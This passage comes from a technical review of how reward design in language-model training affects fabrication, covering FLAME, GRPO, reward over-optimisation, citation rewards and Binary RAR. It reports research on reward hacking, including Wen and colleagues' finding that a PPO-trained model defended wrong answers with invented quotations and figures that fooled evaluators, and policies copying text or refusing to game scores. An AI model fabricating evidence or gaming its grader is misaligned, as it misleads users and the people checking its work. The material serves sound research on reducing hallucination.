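Longer text shows a related effect. FLAME's pilot experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model to write biographies with and without retrieved documents. Retrieval raised precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. The team then trained the model, without retrieval, to prefer the retrieval-based biographies to its own. Precision fell to 23.5%, and each biography averaged 34.9 unsupported claims, up from 22.0 before any fine-tuning. When the team instead used FActScore to choose both the preferred and the rejected examples from the model's own unaided biographies, precision rose to 41.6%.

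Lin and colleagues conclude that the better, retrieval-based biographies contained facts the model did not know, and that training on them taught it to produce unfamiliar details. This is plausible, but the two sets of biographies could also differ in style, and preference training can amplify any such difference. Supervised fine-tuning on the same retrieval-based text lowered precision much less than preference training did. Its precision was 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for fine-tuning on the model's own text.

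In GRPO the policy generates all the answers itself, so the training text does not directly supply unfamiliar facts. Unfamiliar prompts can still train it to fabricate. If a prompt is about an obscure abbot and the scorer rates a full biography above "I don't know", the policy learns to generate full biographies of people it has no information about.

Reward models can also learn a bad default for unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models, both based on Llama-2 7B, to predict factuality. One learned from text by GPT-3.5, which has different knowledge, and the other from text by Llama-2 7B. FActScore supplied the training labels, with +2 for each correct claim and −3 for each incorrect one, but the trained models scored new text from their own knowledge. Only the one trained on GPT-3.5's text greatly overrated unfamiliar answers, probably because its training data included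 many true claims that it could not recognise as true.

PPO with the overrating reward model raised the share of true claims in biographies from 47% to 53%, while PPO with the more cautious model raised it to 64%. For summaries of books and films, the share rose from 45% to 54% with the overrating model and to 80% with the cautious one. After supervised fine-tuning, the policy described *Sam and Friends*, a television puppet show, as being about a yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. After training with the cautious reward model, it described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is still not quite right but includes fewer invented details.

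### Selection finds the scorer's mistakes

Even a scorer that does not generally favour detail or confidence makes some mistakes, and training amplifies them. Suppose one answer in twenty contains a kind of false detail that the scorer rewards but cannot check. A GRPO group of eight includes at least one such answer about 34% of the time, and a group of 64 about 96% of the time. If one such answer scores 1 and the rest score 0, its advantage is √(G − 1) for a group of G answers, or about 2.6 in the smaller group and 7.9 in the larger. A rare error can therefore receive a large update as soon as it appears. The next round contains more such answers, and the process repeats.

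When optimising a surface score increases fabrication, it is a case of reward over-optimisation. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper about stylistic habits in research writing, reviews the main results. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that optimising against a reward model eventually lowers the quality that the model was meant to measure. Skalse and colleagues proved that, except in trivial cases, raising an imperfect reward can lower the true one if every possible policy is allowed. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice or whether the loss takes the form of fabrication.

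Wen and colleagues tested whether the errors that survive selection also deceive people. They used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, and reduced each question to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Llama-2 7B chose an answer and argued for it. The team trained this model with PPO in two separate runs. One used a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. Evaluators from a freelance website had three minutes to read the passage and the argument and judge whether the answer was correct.

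After training, evaluators accepted the model's answers more often, by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model and 6.0 with the specialised one, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialised one. Evaluators used the full three minutes in both conditions, so reduced effort does not seem to explain the change.

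One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with a loose argument about subscriptions. After training, it defended the same answer with quotations and precise economic figures, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated evidence. An evaluator accepted the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

This experiment shows that invented evidence became more persuasive, but not that it became more common, because the model often fabricated evidence before training too and the researchers did not count the cases. In a control run, they trained the model on actual correctness. Its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so the algorithm alone did not cause the problem.

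Checking answers against sources does not solve the problem, because training then favours answers that exploit the checker's weaknesses. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), GRPO with a faithfulness reward raised the share of copied text from 38.8% to 72.8% and cut the average answer from 74 words to 14. Copying from a source is a much smaller fault than inventing one, but the policy learned it in the same way, through selection for a higher score.

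### Rewards that check only the final answer

Training for mathematics and other reasoning tasks often rewards only a correct final answer. Unlike a surface score, this reward is grounded, but it misses false claims in the steps before the answer.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (published at NeurIPS as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), argue that large-scale reasoning training increases fabrication. They compared released reasoning models with similar models that had not had this training. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered truthfully 53.0% of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 45.2%. On HaluEval, where the model must identify the accurate answer, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% and DeepSeek-R1 51.8%. They also examined 200 HaluEval questions that only DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly, and found that most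 of DeepSeek-R1's errors began in an intermediate step.

These comparisons are at most suggestive, because released models differ in more than their rewards. Several of the reasoning models with the worst scores were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's text and had no reinforcement learning of their own. The same results also include an exception to the pattern, as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three factuality tests, for example 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA.

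Li and Ng also offer a mathematical explanation. They argue that when every sampled answer is wrong, the policy gets no learning signal. This explains how an error can survive training but doesn't show that new errors will appear. They also argue that the policy must keep its answers varied to find the rare correct ones, which leaves more room for false statements during the search.

Their remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks each sentence of the reasoning against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the final-answer reward. A correct answer with two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted would receive 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. FSPO also adjusts the GRPO advantage of each sentence, making it negative for contradicted sentences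 in winning answers and positive for supported sentences in losing ones.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, FSPO raised the truthful share on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4% and accuracy on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0%. It also did better than GRPO with only the final-answer reward, using the same mixture of training data and producing answers of similar length. This is a fairer comparison than the one between released models, and it supports checking the steps as well as the final answer. However, the scoring can still reward invented details. If Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts the claim that Bush wound the clock each morning, the sentence scores 0, and if the whole answer has a positive advantage, the sentence keeps it.

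Final-answer grading can also encourage guessing. It usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A wrong answer then scores the same as an abstention, so λ and the threshold λ/(1 + λ) are both 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. Even a random guess, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining under this rule.

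Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. This is the earlier payoff rule in reverse, because setting λ = t/(1 − t) makes the threshold equal to t. A 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9, and a 75% threshold needs 3 (the paper says 2, which contradicts its own formula).

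Their argument is about how developers choose and tune models to do well on benchmarks, and they did not train models under the two grading rules to compare them. The experiment by Kang and colleagues provides part of that comparison. When they changed only the reward for abstaining, guesses were replaced by admissions of ignorance. Several rewards based on checking claims against retrieved evidence also give credit for abstaining.

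### When a surface score need not raise fabrication

If the model knows the facts, a reward for detail mostly produces more true details. In the FLAME experiments, every version of the model wrote a detailed and mostly correct biography of Ji Sung, a well-known actor. For the much less familiar Marianne McAndrew, the version trained only on instruction following wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the full FLAME version wrote a shorter one. The same reward could therefore be fairly safe for a famous reign and harmful for a minor official. Even for familiar subjects, the number of errors can rise with length, because twenty extra claims that are each 95% likely to be true add one false claim on average.

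The scorer may also recognise some falsehoods from memory. Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has led models to repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which raters or reward models can often identify without looking anything up. Training with the overrating reward model in Kang and colleagues' experiments still raised the share of true claims by six to nine percentage points. Such a scorer is least useful for obscure claims, because its own training included little about them.

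Some surface scores do not favour detail. In the comparison of four rewards, training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore slightly shortened the policy's answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that the preferences of reward models and judges differed from people's in more than half of the comparisons that involved vague wording. A policy that learned to write vaguely might make fewer specific false claims, but a history that says only that "many changes occurred" is little more useful to readers than one with errors.

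A strong drift penalty also limits the damage. In the earlier example of the invented clock, with β = 10, training on the style judge would raise the share of clock answers only from 20% to 22%. But the same penalty would also limit the benefit of training on a claim check, which would lower the share only to 18%. Most of the starting model's fabrications would remain, and Kalai and colleagues argue that some of these are unavoidable in a model that has only learned to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

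The penalty can also replace one problem with another. When *Copying Is Not Grounding* added such a penalty to its faithfulness reward, copying stayed at the starting model's level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative.

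## Rewards that check text against supplied sources and citations

Checking a text is simplest when the trainer already has the evidence. If the policy has to summarise an article or answer from a set of passages, a verifier can compare each sentence with those documents without searching for others. This kind of reward measures faithfulness to the documents rather than factuality. If the policy also gives citations, a verifier can check that each cited work exists and supports the sentence citing it.

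### Entailment scoring

One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if anyone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. The premise "A fire broke out in a Pudding Lane bakery early on 2 September 1666" entails "A bakery caught fire in 1666", contradicts "A bakery caught fire in 1665", and leaves open whether a candle started the fire.

To score a text, the trainer gives a classifier the source as the premise and each generated sentence as the hypothesis. The classifier returns a probability p that the source entails the sentence. Contradicted sentences and merely unsupported ones should both get a low p. The trainer can turn p into a reward with a cut-off at 0.5, which gives each sentence 1 or 0, and the average over an answer is then its share of supported sentences. The trainer can also use the logarithm of p, which is −0.11 for p = 0.9, −0.69 for p = 0.5 and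 −4.61 for p = 0.01, so a sentence with almost no support is penalized far more heavily than a doubtful one.

*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, describes a 2018 summariser trained with an entailment score as its reward. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) later applied the idea to T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. In XSum, their main dataset, the opening sentence of a BBC article serves as a summary of the rest. Opening sentences often contain facts missing from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates them learns to add details. Human raters found only 23.6% of these reference summaries fully supported.

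The reward combined log p for the whole summary with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model:

(1 − α) · log p − α · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

By the earlier formula for the best policy, this multiplies a summary's starting probability by p^((1 − α)/α) before rescaling. The exponent is 4 for α = 0.2 and 9 for α = 0.1, so a summary with p = 0.5 keeps 1/16 of its starting weight in the first case and 1/512 in the second.

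| Training of the 11-billion-parameter model | Classifier finds summary entailed | Raters find it fully supported | Average length in tokens | Share of tokens also in article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Supervised, unsupported examples removed | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

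Using the classifier as a reward helped much more than using it to remove bad examples. The version with the weaker penalty, which also sampled more varied summaries in training, doubled the share of summaries that raters accepted. Raters also found that more of its summaries covered the important points (78.0% against 61.6%). The raters were much stricter than the classifier, and many of the errors they caught were small additions, such as a job title that wasn't in the article.

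Some of the improvement came from making fewer or vaguer claims. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as a place or time, and in 13 it had used a vaguer description. For example, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts.

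The same experiments include a comparison with a learned preference reward on summaries of Reddit posts. The classifier labeled 99.4% of summaries as entailed after training on entailment, 94.6% after training on human preferences and 94.1% after supervised training alone. Scores on a separate metric based on question answering were 77.6, 74.2 and 74.3, in the same order. The preference-trained model wrote the longest summaries, averaging 37 tokens compared with 27 for the entailment-trained model. This fits earlier evidence that preference rewards add length without adding faithfulness. But the preference-trained model came from another team and was smaller, so the reward is not the only difference.

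### Long answers and refusals

A one-sentence summary needs one check, while a long answer may need dozens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, took 2,000 texts of 32,000 to 80,000 characters from FineWeb, an open collection of web pages. A language model wrote a question for each text, such as a request to compare two ideas in it or to trace the effects of an event. The policy received the text and the question, and its answer earned

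claim score − 0.2 · format penalty − 0.2 · density penalty

The claim score is 1 if the text supports every claim and 0 otherwise. The verifier, the language model GPT-OSS-120B, labels each sentence and must quote the passage that supports it. It is instructed to use no outside knowledge and to treat a sentence as unsupported unless it finds a clear excerpt. The format penalty is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for an answer with some extra detail, and 1 for an answer that gives only the minimum.

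These weights make adding detail risky. A bare answer that is certain to pass earns 0.8, while a detailed answer earns 1 if all its claims pass and 0 otherwise, so the detailed answer is worth attempting only if its chance of passing exceeds 80%. Ten extra claims with a 98% chance each would all pass about 82% of the time, but at 97% each they would all pass only about 74% of the time.

The training mixture also included short questions, some of them mathematical problems with no solution. A correct short answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and an unreadable format −0.2. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10%, compared with 60% in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. For a third set of long questions, the verifier received the documents but the policy did not.

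The team trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B using GRPO without a drift penalty. FACTS Grounding, in the table, tests long answers based on a supplied document.

| Measure | MiMo-7B, before → after | Qwen3-4B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding: answers with every claim supported | 35.0% → 79.4% | 47.1% → 79.4% |
| FACTS Grounding: claims supported | 85.2% → 94.0% | 83.6% → 93.1% |
| FACTS Grounding: claims per answer | 14.2 → 5.4 | 8.5 → 4.2 |
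| Unanswerable general questions: refused | 71.1% → 85.9% | 53.9% → 96.5% |
| Unanswerable mathematics: refused | 40.6% → 84.4% | 5.5% → 74.2% |
| TriviaQA: correct answers | 36.5% → 45.9% | 33.7% → 45.4% |
| TriviaQA: wrong answers | 61.5% → 27.9% | 65.9% → 28.9% |

For MiMo-7B, unsupported claims fell from about 2.1 to 0.3 per answer, but supported claims also fell, from 12.1 to 5.1. An answer with fewer claims passes the all-or-nothing test more easily, so the rise in the pass rate from 35.0% to 79.4% overstates the improvement. The same model judged answers both in training and on FACTS Grounding, which could inflate the trained policies' scores.

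Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative. One gave a reward when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's, but the number of claims hardly rose. The other rewarded the ratio of new claims to original claims, which produced longer answers and the lowest accuracy of the methods tested. Replacing the all-or-nothing claim score with the share of supported claims made little difference.

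MiMo-7B quickly learned to refuse. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, and its correct answers rose substantially only later. But when the team included an instruction to admit ignorance in half of the training prompts and left it out of the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. The effect of the refusal reward in normal use may therefore depend on keeping such an instruction in the prompt.

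The team also tried checking the reasoning the model writes before its answer. This improved results on FACTS Grounding but lowered them on LongFact, perhaps because the verifier counted tentative steps as false claims. The final recipe checks a short summary of the reasoning instead. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that GRPO with a reward for correct answers alone, which ignores the reasoning, made small models' reasoning less faithful to the supplied text, and that a reward for faithful steps reduced the problem.

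### Rewards for pointing to the evidence

A reader can check a long answer more easily if each sentence cites its evidence. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) trained Llama 2 models with separate rewards for correct content and good citations. Citation recall measures how many sentences have adequate support in the passages they cite, and citation precision measures how many citations contribute to that support. Both rose in most tests, and the separate rewards worked better than one overall reward on almost every measure.

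The model in *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail, following each sentence it writes with a list of source sentences and labelling how it used each one. Suppose one source sentence is the premise about Pudding Lane and another reads "By 5 September most of the City lay in ruins."

- Quotation copies a source sentence or stays very close to its wording: "A fire broke out in Pudding Lane early on 2 September 1666."
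- Compression condenses what the sources state: "A fire that began in Pudding Lane in September 1666 ruined most of the City."
- Inference draws a conclusion that the sources imply: "The fire destroyed most of the City within four days."

The provenance reward compares these labels with a reference answer that GPT-4o annotated and experts checked. For each reference sentence, a program finds the most similar sentence in the policy's answer. If the two are similar enough, it counts the entries that match in document, source sentence and relation. For example, if the reference labels both source sentences as inference, and the policy labels one as inference and the other as quotation, one of the two entries matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The program then averages F1 over the reference sentences. A second reward uses ROUGE-L to compare each generated sentence with its closest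 reference sentence, and the total reward is a weighted sum of the two.

The provenance reward never compares the policy's sentence with the source it cites, so it mainly teaches the policy which sources to cite. If the policy wrongly wrote "within nine days" but gave the right labels, it could still receive the full provenance reward, and its ROUGE-L score would fall only a little.

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in matching the reference labels, raising F1 from 32.5 for the original Qwen3-8B to 50.5. GRPO added less than a point, although a language-model judge's overall score rose from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5. When the team removed the provenance reward, F1 fell to 24.7. Removing the ROUGE-L reward raised F1 to 60.3 but cut BLEU from 42.2 to 24.6, so the labelling and wording goals conflicted to some extent.

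Inference proved hardest. The scores below rate the trained model's labels from 0 to 5.

| Relation | Language-model judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 4.43 | 4.16 |
| Compression | 2.45 | 2.57 |
| Inference | 1.40 | 1.94 |

Untrained models had the same weakness. The judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.33 for quotation and 0.19 for inference. A quotation is easy to trace because it shares words with its source, but an inference may share few words with its evidence, and the model has to gather premises from several places and recognise that the conclusion follows. Quotations also dominate the training data. The scoring lowers inference results further, because a model gets 0 if the reference uses the inference label and the model doesn't, even if it found the right evidence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the label can be subjective. The result still matters for history, where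 writers often have to draw conclusions that no single document states.

### Citations that exist

Models that cite from memory often invent the works themselves. In a Stanford student project, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for citing real papers in answers to medical questions. The policy received no documents. A program searched two scholarly databases, CrossRef and OpenAlex, for each reference, and the answer earned

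R = (valid − 2 · invalid)/N − 0.1 · (uncited sentences/all sentences)

where N is the number of references. An answer without references earned −1. In one example, the original model's answer about irritable bowel syndrome had eight references, two of them real. If every sentence had a citation, this would earn (2 − 12)/8 = −1.25. The trained model's answer had nine references, five of them real, for (5 − 8)/9 = −0.33.

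Training used questions about COVID-19, and the test used 40 other medical questions with four answers each. The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% by training step 750. Verified references rose from 168 to 287 across the 160 answers, or from about 1.1 to 1.8 per answer. Fabricated references fell only from about 6.2 to 5.9 per answer, so most of the improvement came from additional real references. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model without this training, did better than the trained model, with 68.5% of its references fabricated.

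Training beyond step 750 didn't help. The fabricated share was 79.2% at step 1,000, and in a separate continuation with a constant learning rate it reached 79.7% by step 1,479. A 3-billion-parameter model also peaked at step 750. The declines are small enough to be chance, and Goyal suggests several possible causes, including gradual drift from the original model, but doesn't settle on one. The project also used the same 40 questions to choose the best checkpoint and report its result, which may make the peak look slightly better than it was.

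The rule for answers without references was meant to stop the policy from avoiding penalties by citing nothing. But apart from the small penalty for uncited sentences, the reward for an answer with references is 1 − 3h, where h is the fabricated share, so citing nothing scores higher than any answer with more than two thirds of its references fabricated. The trained policy averaged −1.31, so it would have scored higher by dropping all its references. It kept about as many as before training, perhaps because answers without references were too rare in training for GRPO to reinforce them.

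A real citation can still fail to support its sentence. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study on that subject. The trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which earned full credit because they exist, even though they don't answer the question. A historian could likewise cite a genuine book on Restoration London for the cat and the candle, and a database search wouldn't detect the problem. Even a citation to the right book may point to the wrong page. To catch these errors, the verifier needs the text of the cited work so it can run the entailment check on the sentence and the passage.

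### The objection that these rewards favour copying

A copied sentence nearly always passes an entailment check, so a policy can raise its reward by writing less of its own. *Copying Is Not Grounding* puts this into a formula. Let ρ be the share of copied sentences in an answer, and let s_c and s_a be the shares of copied and original sentences that pass the check. The reward is then

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

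In a set of human-labeled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of original ones were unsupported. At those rates, raising the share of copied sentences, ρ, from 0.3 to 0.9 would increase the reward from 0.91 to 0.97 without making the original sentences more reliable. Answers also lost content in the GRPO run described earlier, with the share of expected short answers they contained falling from 45.5% to 27.6%.

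Roit and colleagues relied on the drift penalty to limit copying, which they measured directly. The average length of copied passages rose only slightly, and the summaries took somewhat more of their words from the article. The penalty did not stop their smallest model from learning to write summaries half as long as the references. Wang and colleagues used the density penalty to discourage short answers but did not measure copying, so some of their improvement on FACTS Grounding may come from it. *GenProve* labels copied text, but its reward encourages quotation wherever the reference answer quotes. Goyal's policy had no text to copy and drifted toward famous papers instead.

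Penalising copying directly can fail too. When *Copying Is Not Grounding* subtracted a copy penalty from the reward, the model refused most questions and filled many answers with empty sentences. The paper's own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests. Fewer than half of its words may lie in runs of five or more words copied from the passages. The question alone must not be enough to support it, which excludes "The song was released" as an answer about a song. Finally, the passages must support it with a probability p above 0.5. The credit is then

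1 − log p/log 0.5

or 0.26 for p = 0.6 and 0.85 for p = 0.9. The method also changes GRPO's comparison. Each sentence gets its own advantage, computed against all the sentences in the group's answers, so a copied sentence can't benefit from good ones around it.

The table gives averages over five test sets for Qwen3.5-9B. The error rate covers only sentences that the model wrote itself.

| Training | Error rate | Supported original sentences per answer | Text copied | Questions refused |
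|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 5% |
| Faithfulness reward with drift penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 23% |
| Faithfulness reward with drift and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 80% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has the lowest error rate because the model produces so little text. Across four models and the same five test sets, Authored-Sentence Credit lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and increased supported original sentences by 46%. Human annotators also found fewer errors on one model and one test set, with 24.8% of sentences unsupported after training, down from 33.2% before. Scoring by sentence was not enough on its own, because rewarding each sentence's support without the copying test increased copying in every setting.

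The method has its own drawbacks. It counts a close paraphrase as original, and the policy answers some questions that the passages can't settle, when refusing would be better. The method also gives no credit for exact quotation, which a historian may need when the wording of a letter or treaty is the evidence.

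## Rewards that check claims against retrieved evidence

Many prompts, such as a request for an account of the Great Fire of London, come without a source, so the trainer has to find evidence to check the answer against, usually in Wikipedia or through a web search. The reward measures factuality to the extent that the retrieved pages are reliable and cover the subject.

### From a paragraph to a number

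Most of these rewards follow the same steps as FActScore and VeriScore, splitting the answer into short claims and retrieving passages for each. A verifier then labels each claim supported, contradicted or undecided, and a formula turns the labels into one number.

Suppose the policy writes: "The Great Fire of London broke out in 1665. It started in a bakery on Pudding Lane, burned for four days and destroyed St Paul's Cathedral. Christopher Wren designed the new cathedral." Four of these five claims are true, but the fire broke out in 1666. Precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, is 4/5 = 0.8. An all-or-nothing score is 0, because one claim fails. A second error would lower the precision to 0.6 but leave the all-or-nothing score at 0.

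The designer also has to decide how to score claims that the retrieved evidence neither confirms nor refutes. If the paragraph added that the baker's cat had knocked over a candle, a search would probably not settle whether that was true. The claim would lower the answer's precision but would not affect a score that counts only contradictions.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that the original VeriScore program takes about two minutes to check an answer. They trained on roughly 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so checking them one after another would have taken about 22 days. They ran the searches and model calls in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in total.

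### Why precision alone favours short and trivial answers

Suppose an answer has F supported claims out of T, and the policy could add one more claim that has probability p of being supported. Adding it changes the expected precision from F/T to (F + p)/(T + 1), which is an increase only if p is greater than F/T. The threshold is therefore the answer's own precision, which rises as the answer improves, whereas the payoff rule described earlier had a fixed threshold of λ/(1 + λ). A biography with half its claims supported gains from a detail that has a 60% chance of being supported. An answer that consists of one certain fact can't gain from any addition, and every doubtful detail lowers its expected score.

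Adding a claim that is certain to be true never lowers precision, even if it tells the reader little. Adding five statements such as "London is a city in England" to the paragraph about the fire would raise its precision from 0.8 to 0.9 without correcting the wrong year.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran into both problems. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt. Average precision on six tests rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. In an early reinforcement learning experiment, they asked the policy who Leon Wildes was. Its answer began with the statements that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. The rest was a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

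### Precision, detail and relevance

Their reward for a correctly formatted answer has three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + a · log(1 + F) + b · J

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero. It also slightly favours longer answers, because one supported claim out of one gives 0.5 and 20 out of 20 give 0.95. The paragraph about the fire gets 4/6, or 0.67. The second term rewards detail, with a smaller gain for each further supported claim. The third term, J, compares the policy's answer with one that the untrained model writes for the same prompt. The untrained model also acts as the judge, and J is 1 if it picks the policy's answer and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted answer gets −1.

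The weight a changes how probable a new claim must be before it is worth adding. If an answer has 20 claims, all supported, the new claim's chance of being true must exceed 95% when a is 0, 94% when a is 0.01 and 86% when a is 0.1.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of this reward, using a variant of GRPO after the supervised stage. The table gives averages over the six tests. The last column shows how each policy's answers compared with the original model's, as judged by GPT-4o.

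| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
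| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers less relevant than the original model's but not less detailed, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. Adding the detail term made them even less relevant while raising both precision and the number of supported claims, because the policy added general facts that were easy to get right. Someone who looked only at the factual scores would have chosen the policy with the least useful answers. Adding the relevance term solved most of the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

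The paper's main model sets a to 0, so its reward uses only precision and relevance. It cut unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 and added 5.5 supported ones. On biographies, though, precision rose only from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims still lacked support. Training and testing used different models to check claims, which makes it less likely that the policy learned the quirks of one verifier. However, both checks followed the VeriScore procedure, and no people checked the results.

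### One verdict on the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler design, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). A verifier reads the whole answer together with the retrieved passages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Because the verifier doesn't split the answer into claims, it processed two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

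The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Before training, the team ran a web search based on the answer stored with each prompt and saved up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search selected eight passages from those pages for each new answer. If an answer contained a fabricated claim that the saved pages didn't cover, the verifier had no evidence against it.

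The following table shows the scores for versions of the paragraph about the fire, assuming the verifier makes no mistakes and no source mentions a cat.

| Answer | Precision | F/(T + 1) | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims, wrong year | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Five claims, year corrected | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Four claims, year left out | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Year corrected, invented cat added | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1 |
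| Only "Christopher Wren designed the new cathedral" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | undefined | 0 | 1 |

Binary RAR is the strictest of the three on the wrong year and the most lenient on the cat. That leniency matters for history, where many invented details are too minor for any source to contradict.

The binary score also does not reward padding an answer that already passes. The earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty multiplies the starting probability of every passing answer by the same factor, exp(1/β). Passing answers therefore keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the starting model, which may help preserve its style and other skills.

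However, short answers pass more easily, as they did with the all-or-nothing claim score for supplied texts, and abstaining always passes. On a short question, answering has an expected reward equal to the chance of being right, so it is never better than "I don't know". Only the drift penalty keeps the policy answering. In one test with β = 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. (In the main experiments the team used 0.001 for the larger of its two models and 0.003 for the smaller, so the safe value seems to depend on the model.)

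The main experiments compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. The long-answer column gives the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and a set of questions on topics that users ask chatbots about. The short-answer column gives the share of wrong answers, averaged over PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AlpacaEval measures the quality of general answers, and the last column averages it with nine other tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions.

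| Training | Long answers: unsupported claims | Short answers: wrong | AlpacaEval | Ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitating the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on factuality | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

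The quality judge, a surface-scored reward, slightly increased fabrication in long answers. In an example from the same paper, correcting a factual error raised a judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Both rewards that checked evidence cut fabrication substantially. Binary RAR barely lowered the AlpacaEval score, while the VeriScore reward lowered it by 12.5 points. The rewards ranked the same way on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where unsupported claims in long answers fell from 66.2% to 46.9% with VeriScore and to 37.7% with Binary RAR.

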